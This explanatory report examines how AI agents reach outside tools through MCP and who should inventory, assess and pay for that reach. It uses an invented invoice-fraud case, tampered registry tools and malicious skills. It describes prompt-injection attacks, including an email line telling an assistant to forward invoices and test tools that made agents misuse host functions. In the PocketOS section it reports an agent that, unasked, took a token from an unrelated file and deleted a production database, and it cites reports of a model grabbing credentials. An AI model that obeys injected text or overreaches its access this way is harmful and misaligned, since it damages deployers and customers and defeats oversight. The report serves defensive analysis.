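# Who must know what an AI agent can reach through its tools

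## How agents use outside tools, and what each party can see

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with little human approval between steps. A tool is any outside software the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database, a payment service or a file converter. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, and that cannot send an email or move money by itself. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time. With tools, the software carries out the steps itself.

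In late 2024, agents mostly used tools to look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that time, tools that change something in the outside world, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, grew from 27% to 65% of use. The study estimates use from downloads, which reflect what programmers try out better than they reflect routine office work, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

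Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The model provider trains and supplies the language model. The agent provider builds the agent around that model and offers it under its own name. Tool authors write or run the tools, and public or private directories called registries list them so that agents and developers can find them. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority and gives it access to mail, files and money. Each party sees only part of what the agent can do. Law and policy have to settle who must list everything it can do, who must judge whether the combination is safe, and who pays if it turns out to be unsafe.

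### An invoice agent and its four tools

The example in this section is an invented firm with 200 employees that handles its bills with an invoice agent. The firm bought the agent from a vendor, who built it on another company's model. The agent has a mailbox, access to the accounting system, and a payment tool that can send up to EUR 10,000 from the firm's bank account without anyone's approval. Its fourth tool, a free, open-source document converter from a public registry, turns scans and PDF files into plain text. The example leaves open whether the converter came with the agent, an employee added it later, or the agent found it while running, because the law can treat these cases differently.

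The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in November 2024. Most large agent developers now support it. According to its July 2026 release notes, its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP has a name for each part of the connection. The application that runs the agent is the host. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools, and it can run on the firm's own machine or on someone else's computers far away. The host keeps a separate connection to each server. Following the official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), one invoice passes through these steps:

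1. The host asks each server what tools it has. The server returns a list in which every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The converter's entry might describe a tool that "turns a PDF or scan into text" and takes one file.
2. The host merges the lists from all servers into one and gives it to the model, together with the task and the conversation so far.
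3. The invoice has arrived as a scan, so the model selects the converter. It does this by putting out a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the file to convert. That text is the tool call. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
4. The host picks up the call and passes it to the converter's server, which runs its own code on the file.
5. The server returns the text of the invoice. The host adds this result to the conversation, and the model selects the next step, perhaps entering the amount in the accounts.

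The model chooses based on the tool's description. The converter's code is never part of the exchange, so neither the model nor the host can check the description against it. The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol requires hosts to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and the protocol has no way to enforce this.

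Li and Gao (2025) studied four popular hosts in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. The hosts asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but they also offered an automatic mode, and they carried out the model's calls without verifying them. A firm that uses an agent to process invoices has good reason to choose the automatic mode, because it would save little work if it had to confirm every step.

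Because the model reads whatever its tools return, an attacker can try prompt injection by placing text in material the agent reads, hoping the agent will wrongly follow it as an instruction. For example, an email to the firm could contain a line asking the assistant to forward last month's invoices to a new address. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models cannot reliably tell such a line from an order by their owner.

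### When the tool list changes

An agent's list of tools can change after purchase. An employee can connect another server, and a server already in place can add a tool or change a tool's description. Some agents also use dynamic tool discovery, which means they connect to tools outside their original list while running. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on agent permissions, describes a general move away from agents with a fixed set of possible actions.

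In MCP, a host can subscribe to notices of changes to the tool list. When a notice arrives, the host normally fetches the new list, so the model can use a new tool in the middle of a task. The overview of the Model Context Protocol describes these notices as "best effort" and advises hosts to check for changes themselves as well. The hosts that Li and Gao studied refreshed their lists only after a restart, a change of settings or a manual reconnection, so users saw old descriptions until then.

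A larger gap is that the notices cover only changes to the list of tools, which gives their names, descriptions and inputs. If a new version of the converter keeps the same name, description and inputs but does something extra with each file, the list does not change and no notice is sent. When the server runs on the author's computers, the firm does not even have a new version to install. Its assessment from the day of purchase is then out of date, and nobody at the firm has received any sign of the change.

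In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries advised organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify the list regularly (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). This would close much of the gap for software that the firm installs itself. However, the firm would lose some of the benefit of dynamic discovery, and someone would have to check every update a tool's author publishes.

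### Reach belongs to the combination

Reach is everything an agent can read, change or send through its combined tools, permissions and credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. A list of tool names can badly understate reach. In Stein's example, a user can give ChatGPT access to their Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a general browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code and holds the right token. The list would mention Drive only in the first case. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents inherit credentials and network access from the machine they run on, whether or not anyone meant to grant them.

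An agent's reach also depends on how its tools combine. Office programs ordinarily read private mail and send data out, but an agent that can do both can leak the mail. Willison names a third ingredient, exposure to text that an outsider controls, and argues that an agent with all three is easy to trick into handing over its owner's data. A mailbox alone supplies two of the three, since it holds private messages and anybody can write to it. Willison also cites a tool server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that contained all three, so assessing an agent's reach requires checking what each product can do rather than counting products.

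The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more. The invoice agent's four tools give 6 pairs and 11 combinations. Adding a calendar raises these to 10 and 26, and ten tools give 45 and 1,013. Most of these combinations are harmless, and a sensible assessor would not test them one by one. But someone who reviews only the calendar before approving it has examined none of the 15 combinations it adds.

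*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of tools can each pass a safety check but fail it when combined, no matter how well each set is built. Its model consists of capabilities and rules, where each rule states that certain capabilities, when all present, produce another. An agent can reach the capabilities it starts with and any that the rules produce from them, applied repeatedly until nothing new appears. Suppose the only rule is that capabilities *a* and *b* together produce a forbidden result *f*. An agent with only *a* or only *b* cannot reach *f*, but an agent with both can.

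The example is tiny, and Spera acknowledges that security engineers have known about the phenomenon for decades. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% of the runs contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The figure doesn't measure how often such joint dependence does harm. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method.

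A computer can quickly work out what a large agent can reach, provided that somebody has written down every capability and every rule. The running time grows roughly in line with the number of capabilities and the size of the rules, so the combinatorial explosion is less of an obstacle than it looks. Willison's test takes even less computation, since it needs only three yes-or-no answers for each tool. The hard part is getting a complete and current list of capabilities and rules, with a true account of what each tool does.

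### How the firm loses EUR 60,000

The converter works properly for some months. Then a new version converts documents just as well but also copies each one to an outside server. The agent keeps using it. The documents include supplier invoices and direct-debit forms, and the forms contain the bank details of 3,000 customers.

The thieves who run the outside server now know whom the firm buys from, what it buys and what its suppliers' invoices look like. They forge six invoices of EUR 10,000 each, with new bank account numbers, and email them to the firm. The agent reads the forgeries, enters them in the accounts and pays them. The firm loses EUR 60,000, and the details of its 3,000 customers have leaked.

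Every tool except the converter did what the firm had allowed. The converter never touched the bank account, and the payment tool never exceeded its limit, but that limit applied to each payment rather than to the total. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting what an agent can accumulate over many permitted actions one of the main unsolved problems in the field. A daily ceiling on payments would have been easy to set and would have reduced the loss, but it would not have helped the customers.

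The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, uses it to gain the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies also warn that a tool may run outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. The invoice firm's log would accurately show that the agent sent a file to the converter and received text back.

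### Who knows what

Nobody in the example had all the facts. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, regard this as normal in AI supply chains. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while the organisation using it understands its own use best and may never hear of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk is not passed on: companies keep it confidential, they do not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when several companies' products interact. The invoice firm's problem is mostly the third. Whoever changed the converter knew that it copied documents, and the firm knew that its agent could pay EUR 10,000 without approval.

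Some of this ignorance is deliberate. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This protects the firm, which would not want the converter's author to learn about its bank connection. But it also keeps an honest author from noticing that their hobby project is being used alongside a payment tool.

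The merged tool list passes through the model provider's systems with each request. Li and Gao relied on this when they used OpenAI's logs to study what hosts were sending. A model provider could therefore learn the names and descriptions of the invoice agent's tools, if its contracts and its customers' privacy allowed it, but not what the converter's code does.

| Party | Knows | Cannot know from its own position | Could learn, and at what cost |
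|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's abilities and known weaknesses; its own test results | What a tool's code does; what the firm's credentials open | Tool names and descriptions, from the requests it receives; the cost is to customers' privacy, and contracts may forbid it |
| Agent provider | The agent's design; the tools it supplied or tested | Tools that the firm adds later; the access that the firm grants | The current tool list, if the agent reports it back; cheap to build, but customers must agree. Testing each new combination costs far more |
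| Tool author | The tool's code and each change to it | The other tools beside it; the agent's payment limit | Very little without breaking the separation between servers; it can ask its users, though a free tool's author may not know who they are |
| Registry | The listing, the account behind it and often the number of downloads | Which agents use the tool, with what credentials and for what data | Suspicious code, by scanning each version; Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries, so the scale is manageable, but code on a remote server stays out of view |
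| Deployer | Its data, its credentials and limits, and the tools it connected itself | The model's hidden weaknesses; silent changes in a tool | A full list of tools and access, for staff time; a tool's real behaviour, for specialist review of each version or a watch on outgoing traffic |

The deployer comes closest to seeing everything an agent can reach, and seeing it has become easier. Since July 2026, MCP requests to remote servers have carried the tool's name in a header, so a checkpoint on the deployer's network can read the name and block any tool that is not on the approved list. Requests to tools that run on the same machine as the agent don't pass through that checkpoint. However, the host already holds the merged list of tools every time the agent works. The agent provider writes the host and the deployer usually runs it, so between them they could easily keep a record of that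 list.

Many deployers do not even know which agents they have. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 82% of enterprises had AI agents on their systems that they had not known about, TechInformed reported. A security company, which has an interest in a high number, paid for the survey. But even if the true figure were half that, many firms would have unknown agents whose tools they could not list.

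Working out afterwards which agent caused a failure takes a lot of work. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment in which researchers tried to do this for several cooperating agents. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failure logs and remained unsure about 15 to 30% of the cases. The best AI system identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These investigators had complete logs, whereas after the invoice fraud separate companies hold the logs, and the converter's author may have kept none.

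### Three duties

Three separate duties follow from this. Inventory means keeping a current record of an agent's tools, permissions, credentials and data flows. Risk assessment means judging what could go wrong given what the agent can reach, deciding whether that risk is acceptable, and repeating both steps when the agent's reach changes. Liability is the duty to pay for harm.

Inventory, assessment and liability require different things, though giving all three to one party would be simplest. The firm has the access needed for an inventory because it issued the credentials. Assessment requires expertise in how agents fail, which the vendor is much more likely to have than a firm of 200 people. Liability requires money, and it deters best when it falls on someone who could have prevented the harm. The author of a free converter could have prevented it more easily than anyone, but may have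 neither money nor a contract with the firm.

If the firm keeps the list and the vendor does the assessing, the vendor's judgement may be wrong when the last list it received is incomplete or out of date. Reed and colleagues, however, object to making one party responsible for everything, because it would then answer for matters it doesn't know about or control. They would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible and have the others share responsibility according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Nugteren likewise wants responsibility to depend on what each party can see, with those who see the real deployment doing most of the testing.

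A serious problem with tying duties to knowledge is that a party can then shrink its duties by not looking. A vendor that never asks which tools its customers have added will know less than one that does, and should not be better off for it. It is fairer to judge a party by what it could have learned with reasonable effort than by what it happened to know. By that standard, the missing inventory counts against the invoice firm and its vendor, even though neither knew what the converter was doing. Strict liability goes further and makes a party pay regardless of what it knew, which gives it a reason to find out. Internal policies and contracts can settle part of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies, and the firm can write its contract with the vendor to match, but neither the policies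 nor the contract would bind a stranger who published a converter for free.

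## Public tool registries and tools that change after installation

The invoice firm found its converter in a public registry, which was the only organisation between the stranger who wrote the code and the firm's agent. A registry is an obvious place to check tools because one check can serve thousands of users. But registries differ widely in what they check, and the official one checks little beyond who published the tool.

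### What the official MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of tool servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among others, and still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores only metadata, such as a server's name, description and version and where to get it. Most of the code is in package registries such as npm and PyPI, which are large download sites for software, and some of it runs on the authors' own computers.

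The Registry mainly checks the publisher's identity. Every server name starts with a prefix that belongs to a GitHub account or an internet domain. To list a tool as "com.example/converter", the publisher must prove control of example.com. The Registry then checks that the package belongs to the same publisher. For an npm package, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, the server's name must appear in a file inside the package, which only someone who controls the package could have added.

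Until the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9, the Registry skipped its ownership check for container images, a common form of packaged software, whenever the site hosting the image was too busy to respond. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), any logged-in publisher could then claim someone else's image.

The Registry does not verify that the publisher of a server that runs on a remote computer controls the address in the listing. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who has proved control of example.com can list an address on a completely different domain.

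Once a listing in the Registry is public, its version number and other metadata cannot change. A publisher also cannot list a range of versions, so each new version needs a new listing. But these rules cover only the description of the software, so a remote server's author can still replace its code without changing the listing.

The maintainers of the MCP Registry leave code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy the catalogue. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but keep servers with known security weaknesses. They tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaims responsibility for every listed server and recommends that users evaluate each one themselves.

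This division of labour makes some sense because the maintainers do not intend agents to use the Registry directly. They expect marketplaces to copy its data and add their own ratings, scans or selection. Whether a firm gets any protection therefore depends on which marketplace it uses.

GitHub runs one such marketplace, and the moderation policy names it as an example of a registry that should moderate in more depth. When researchers submitted a test entry to eleven registries in April 2026, only GitHub's blocked it. An organisation can go further and run a private registry. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes one in which a version can remain a draft, unavailable for production use, until someone marks it as active. The invoice firm could have held back the converter's update this way, but it would still have needed someone able to review the update.

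### An email tool that began copying messages

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The tool, postmark-mcp, let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its author had taken Postmark's public code and published it on npm under the same name. Koi found that fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the author's server. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

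Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national cyber-security team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. Fifteen clean versions in two days is a short track record. A firm that refused any package less than a month old would have avoided this one.

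Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, guessing that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the package's author would have received 3,000 to 15,000 copies daily. But ThaiCERT counted only 1,643 downloads in total, little more than Koi's figure for one week, and one organisation can download a package many times, so the number of victims could be far below 300.

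The agents using the tool had little chance of noticing, because every email went out normally. Koi's scanner flagged the new version because it behaved differently from the old one, and npm had both versions and could have compared them too. A deployer could have spotted the extra recipient in its mail logs. Postmark could have found the impostor by searching npm for its own name, since Postmark had never published its server there.

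The official Registry's identity checks would probably not have stopped the author from listing the tool, because he controlled his own GitHub account and npm package, and Koi found that he used his real name. A listing would have carried his account name instead of Postmark's domain, so a careful user could have seen that Postmark had not published it. That user might still have installed the tool, since individuals write many useful tools for other companies' services.

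### Hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub

The postmark-mcp author waited, however briefly, before adding the harmful code, but many tools on ClawHub were harmful from the start. ClawHub is a public marketplace for "skills", add-ons that give new abilities to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In early 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on offer with the help of an OpenClaw agent. They found 341 malicious skills (12%), 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign, SC Media reported.

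By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi (2026) had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. That was more than double its earlier count, though the malicious share had fallen below 8%. The malicious skills now included PDF tools of the kind the invoice firm was looking for, as well as fake security scanners.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender also found malicious skills, about 17% of those it analysed in the first weeks, and that Trend Micro confirmed that some skills installed a program that steals data from Mac computers. Unit 42 adds that a skill has all the permissions of the agent that installs it. A malicious PDF skill could therefore act through any account the agent was logged in to, including the firm's accounting system.

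ClawHub's operators could have audited the whole catalogue, as one researcher and one agent did. Recognising a single campaign would have caught 98% of the first 341 malicious skills. Detection would have become harder after that, since Koi found about 25 new categories of attack in its update.

### What the registries let through

In April 2026 the security company OX Security submitted a test entry to eleven public tool registries, and nine accepted it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes those nine as successfully "poisoned", but *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the entry was harmless. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says that only GitHub's registry blocked the entry, and gives no result for the eleventh.

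Nine of the eleven registries accepted the test entry, which shows that most of them would publish an entry without a security review. The test did not measure how long a harmful entry would have stayed up or how many people would have installed it. One entry per registry is a small sample, and OX Security sells products that guard against the problem. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that marketplaces do the checking that the official Registry leaves to them.

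Li and Gao had measured the registries on a much larger scale in the summer of 2025. Four of the six registries they studied only linked to code stored elsewhere, and 99% of those 52,539 links led to GitHub. When a developer closed or renamed a GitHub account, a stranger could register the old name and put different code at the same address. Li and Gao found 212 listings exposed through closed accounts and 304 through renamed ones, together about 1% of the links. The registries could have found these listings by checking their links regularly, without having to judge anyone's code.

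On one registry, mcp.so, some tool authors had left their credentials in the public setup instructions. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens among 5,659 sets of instructions, and five still worked. Anyone who copied one of the more powerful tokens could have changed the author's tool for all its users. The registry's operators could have found the tokens with free software that detects them automatically.

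Among 44,499 tools written in Python, Li and Gao found only 14 with malicious instructions in their descriptions, and most of these looked like demonstrations. But they deliberately limited the search to descriptions containing a particular attention-seeking marker and to suspicious return messages. It would have missed a tool like postmark-mcp, which had an ordinary description and did its harm in the code. The much higher share of harmful tools on ClawHub comes from a different kind of marketplace and a later date, so the two figures do not show a trend.

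Li and Gao also treated frequent updates as a possible warning sign. About 5.5% of the MCP packages on npm had at least 20 versions. Frequent updates are a weak signal, because well-maintained software also changes often, and postmark-mcp turned harmful at its sixteenth version, before reaching 20.

The hosts did not make up for the registries' gaps. Li and Gao placed misleading text in test tools and tried it on ten combinations of host and model, five times each. When the text was in an error message, the agent misused the host's built-in functions in 80 to 100% of attempts, depending on the combination. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the hosts failed to verify calls regardless of the model. Three of the four hosts also hid the details of each call by default, so a user would have seen only that a task had succeeded.

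Automatic updates make this worse. Li and Gao note that npx, a common command for starting local MCP servers, fetches the newest version from npm. A user who started postmark-mcp this way could have moved from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 just by restarting the assistant.

### The dispute over the protocol's design

The registry test was a small part of OX Security's report, which mainly criticized how MCP starts a tool on the user's own machine. The host reads a command from a settings file and runs it, so an outsider who can change the settings can run almost any command on that machine. OX Security did this on six live commercial platforms. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable and found about 7,000 of them openly reachable from the internet.

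OX Security called this a design flaw and asked Anthropic to change the protocol, but Anthropic declined. By OX Security's account, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input. LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, and Microsoft gave much the same answer, according to BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

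The best argument for OX Security's view is that the same mistake appeared in many separate products. A single developer who forgets to check input is probably at fault, but when many forget, the software kit they share has made the mistake too easy. A change to the official kits would reach all of them, whereas OX Security had to make more than 30 separate disclosures to get individual projects fixed. The MCP project gives this view some support by acknowledging in its security policy that many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns that several of its kits share.

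Anthropic's side also has a strong argument, made by MCPProxy (2026), a company that makes security software for MCP. A protocol that starts local tools has to run commands, because starting a program means running a command. Removing this ability would break hundreds of existing servers. The protocol also provides no way to tell whether a command came from the machine's owner or from a stranger filling in a web form, but the developer who built the form can tell.

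OX Security proposed that the official kits run only commands on an approved list, but its own results weaken the case for this remedy. Two of the products it broke into, Flowise and Upsonic, already had such lists, and OX Security got around them because an approved program could start other programs. According to DEV Community, OX Security also proposed requiring developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before their software could run arbitrary commands. A careless developer could still switch it on, but the risk would be hard to miss, and existing tools could keep working after a small change.

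On balance, the developer who lets strangers supply commands is mainly responsible for the result, because only that developer knows where the input comes from. But the maker of the kit can warn every developer at once with little effort, and it is reasonable to expect it to do more than publish a page of guidance. After the report, the project added a warning to its documentation and recommended a different connection for high-security uses, but MCPProxy notes that local launching remained the default.

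Neither side's position would have helped the invoice firm, because the firm or its vendor meant to run the converter and the command that started it was legitimate. The harm came from what the program did afterwards.

### What registries could owe their users

The usual proposals are for registries to name the publisher, pin the version, warn users about harmful tools and screen the code. The official Registry already does part of the first two. Warnings and screening would take more resources, and volunteers run many of these registries.

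Naming the publisher takes little effort and makes impersonation harder. It does little to prevent a real, named person from acting against users, as the postmark-mcp author did. It could help a victim find someone to sue, but a GitHub account is not a legal name and address. Whether the publisher can be identified that way also matters for whether the registry itself has to pay under the platform liability rules of the EU Product Liability Directive.

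Pinning the version would have protected anyone who had installed postmark-mcp before 17 September. It only works if the host installs exactly the version in the listing, not the newest one. It would not have helped on ClawHub, where the skills were harmful from the beginning, and it does not work for remote servers. A firm that stays on an old version also misses security fixes. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), a public warning, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version. A firm that waited two weeks before each ordinary update would have avoided that version, provided that someone else was examining new versions during that time.

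That warning also shows what a recall notice for a tool can look like. Snyk, a software security company, told users to remove the package, replace any credentials sent through it and search their mail logs. By then the author had deleted the package from npm, but Koi pointed out that copies already installed kept sending mail to his server.

Recalls through the official Registry are weaker. When its maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to remove it too. The maintainers expect marketplaces to copy the data about once an hour, which would be fast enough if they all did. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the project's GitHub pages, a developer from two of Microsoft's software marketplaces worried that a slow marketplace could delay an urgent removal. A change from February 2026 lets publishers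 mark their own versions as outdated or deleted and attach a message, according to GitCode, which hosts a copy of the Registry's code. This helps honest publishers who discover a mistake, but dishonest ones have no reason to use it.

A larger obstacle is that the Registry has no record of who has installed a tool, and a firm without an inventory can do little with a recall notice. However, public databases already publish warnings that software can read, such as OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), which covers a package posing as an official MCP database tool. An agent provider could have the host compare its merged tool list with these warnings every day. This would take far less work than reviewing code, and the registry would not have to identify its users.

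Screening is the most demanding duty, and the maintainers of the official Registry have a fair objection to it. In the same discussion, one of them wrote that the project had "no long term operational resourcing" and hoped to find automated or community-driven help. A legal duty to review every version could close small registries and leave a few large companies in control of which tools people can find. However, some of the world's richest technology companies back the official Registry, and they benefit from a large supply of tools. It would be sensible to expect more from a registry with that kind of backing, or one that earns money from its listings, than from a hobbyist's index. Checking for dead links and exposed credentials takes little enough work to expect of almost anyone.

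Another objection is that screening gives false assurance. NHI Mgmt Group, which works on the security of software identities, argues that teams start to treat a catalogue as a security control once it shows ownership and version details, even when the checks behind it are light. Similar names add to the problem. OX Security advises firms to use only official directories, such as the "official GitHub MCP Registry". A hurried employee could easily confuse this with the official MCP Registry, whose maintainers promise almost no moderation.

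Registries should check tools even though a check can give false assurance, and they should describe each check precisely to reduce that risk. A registry could state for each version whether anyone scanned it, when, and for what. "Scanned for known malware on 3 March" is a much narrower claim than "verified", and the deployer can use it in its own assessment. Manufacturers checking components under the EU Cyber Resilience Act face the same issue, because they also have to decide how far to trust someone else's review.

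The hardest tools to screen are those that behave badly only in real use. A registry could run each version in an isolated test environment, give it fake documents and watch where it sends data. This would catch a converter that copies every file, but miss one that waits a month before copying anything, or one that copies only documents containing bank details when the test files have none. A remote server's author could treat the registry's tests differently from ordinary users, or change the code as soon as the tests were over. Testing a tool alone also doesn't show what could happen when an agent combines it with others.

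The deployer can limit the damage without knowing what the code does. OX Security recommends running MCP tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. A converter that runs on the firm's own machine does not need an internet connection to turn a scan into text. If the firm had blocked that connection, the new version could not have sent the documents anywhere. The firm cannot do this with a remote converter, because using it requires sending documents to the author's computers.

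## The PocketOS deletion: a credential nobody had listed

The invoice firm lost its money because someone had tampered with one of its tools. An agent can do as much damage without an attacker or a faulty tool if it comes across a key that nobody meant it to use. This happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses.

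### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS was using Cursor, a program in which an AI agent helps write software. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor's maker was the agent provider, and Anthropic was the model provider. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. Railway was roughly a tool author, except that nobody had connected its service to the agent as a tool.

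The fullest account comes from the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote while the data was still missing. It gives these steps:

1. On a Friday afternoon the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
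3. It looked for a key and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway one request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identification number. Railway's system accepted the token and ran the command without asking anyone to confirm it.
5. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The backups of the volume disappeared with it.

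The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could do anything else.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken the rules it was given. Much of the press coverage led with this "confession", but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The deletion request is much better evidence. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed it and printed the same command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

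### Two days without the data

Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

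Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that this took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who have not set up backups, and the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Most of the lasting harm to PocketOS and its customers therefore came from the two days of disruption. A published recovery procedure, which Crane demanded in his post, might have prevented much of it.

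Railway then added a delay to the delete command. Customers already had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through its website, but deletions through the API, the channel that other software uses, took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same delay for the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

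### What each company knew

PocketOS knew that it had made a token and saved it in a file. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane's later reply to a critic, in which he conceded that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He did not know the token's scope, and Railway had not warned him of it. He could more easily have found out where the backups were, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane calls that fact "buried", but some of his customers could not operate without PocketOS, which was a good reason to read the page and keep a recent copy of the data elsewhere.

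Cursor could not know what the token gave access to or where Railway kept its backups. However, the agent's command passed through Cursor's software with the word "volumeDelete" in plain text, so Cursor could have stopped it and asked a person. Crane says that Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. He also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in enforcing the limits of Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had allowed its agent to run commands without approval. If it had, Cursor would deserve much less of the blame.

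Anthropic knew nothing about the token or the backups, but it had studied how its model behaved when a task went wrong. In February 2026 it published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In more than a hundred coding scenarios, the model was more cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions, including deleting data volumes. But when it had to operate ordinary programs through the screen and the task was impossible, it frequently used workarounds that nobody had approved, even when its instructions discouraged them.

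The evidence on credentials is also mixed. In the same screen-based tests, the model took obviously unwanted shortcuts, such as grabbing credentials to get past a login, slightly less often than its predecessor did. But NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by the model during internal use. In one case, according to American Bazaar, it used a GitHub access token that was not its own. Anthropic had good reason to warn agent providers that the model might take any key it could find, even though it could not have predicted what would happen at PocketOS.

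Railway knew the most, because it had issued the token, written the command and stored the backups. It had also seen the same command wipe out a customer's live data on 13 April, eleven days earlier. The customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard", meaning the 48-hour delay, and that the deletion was permanent. The reply has no exact date and may have come after the PocketOS incident, but the API documentation it quoted already described the deletion as permanent. Cooper's surprise suggests that the chief executive did not know what support staff and documentation writers knew.

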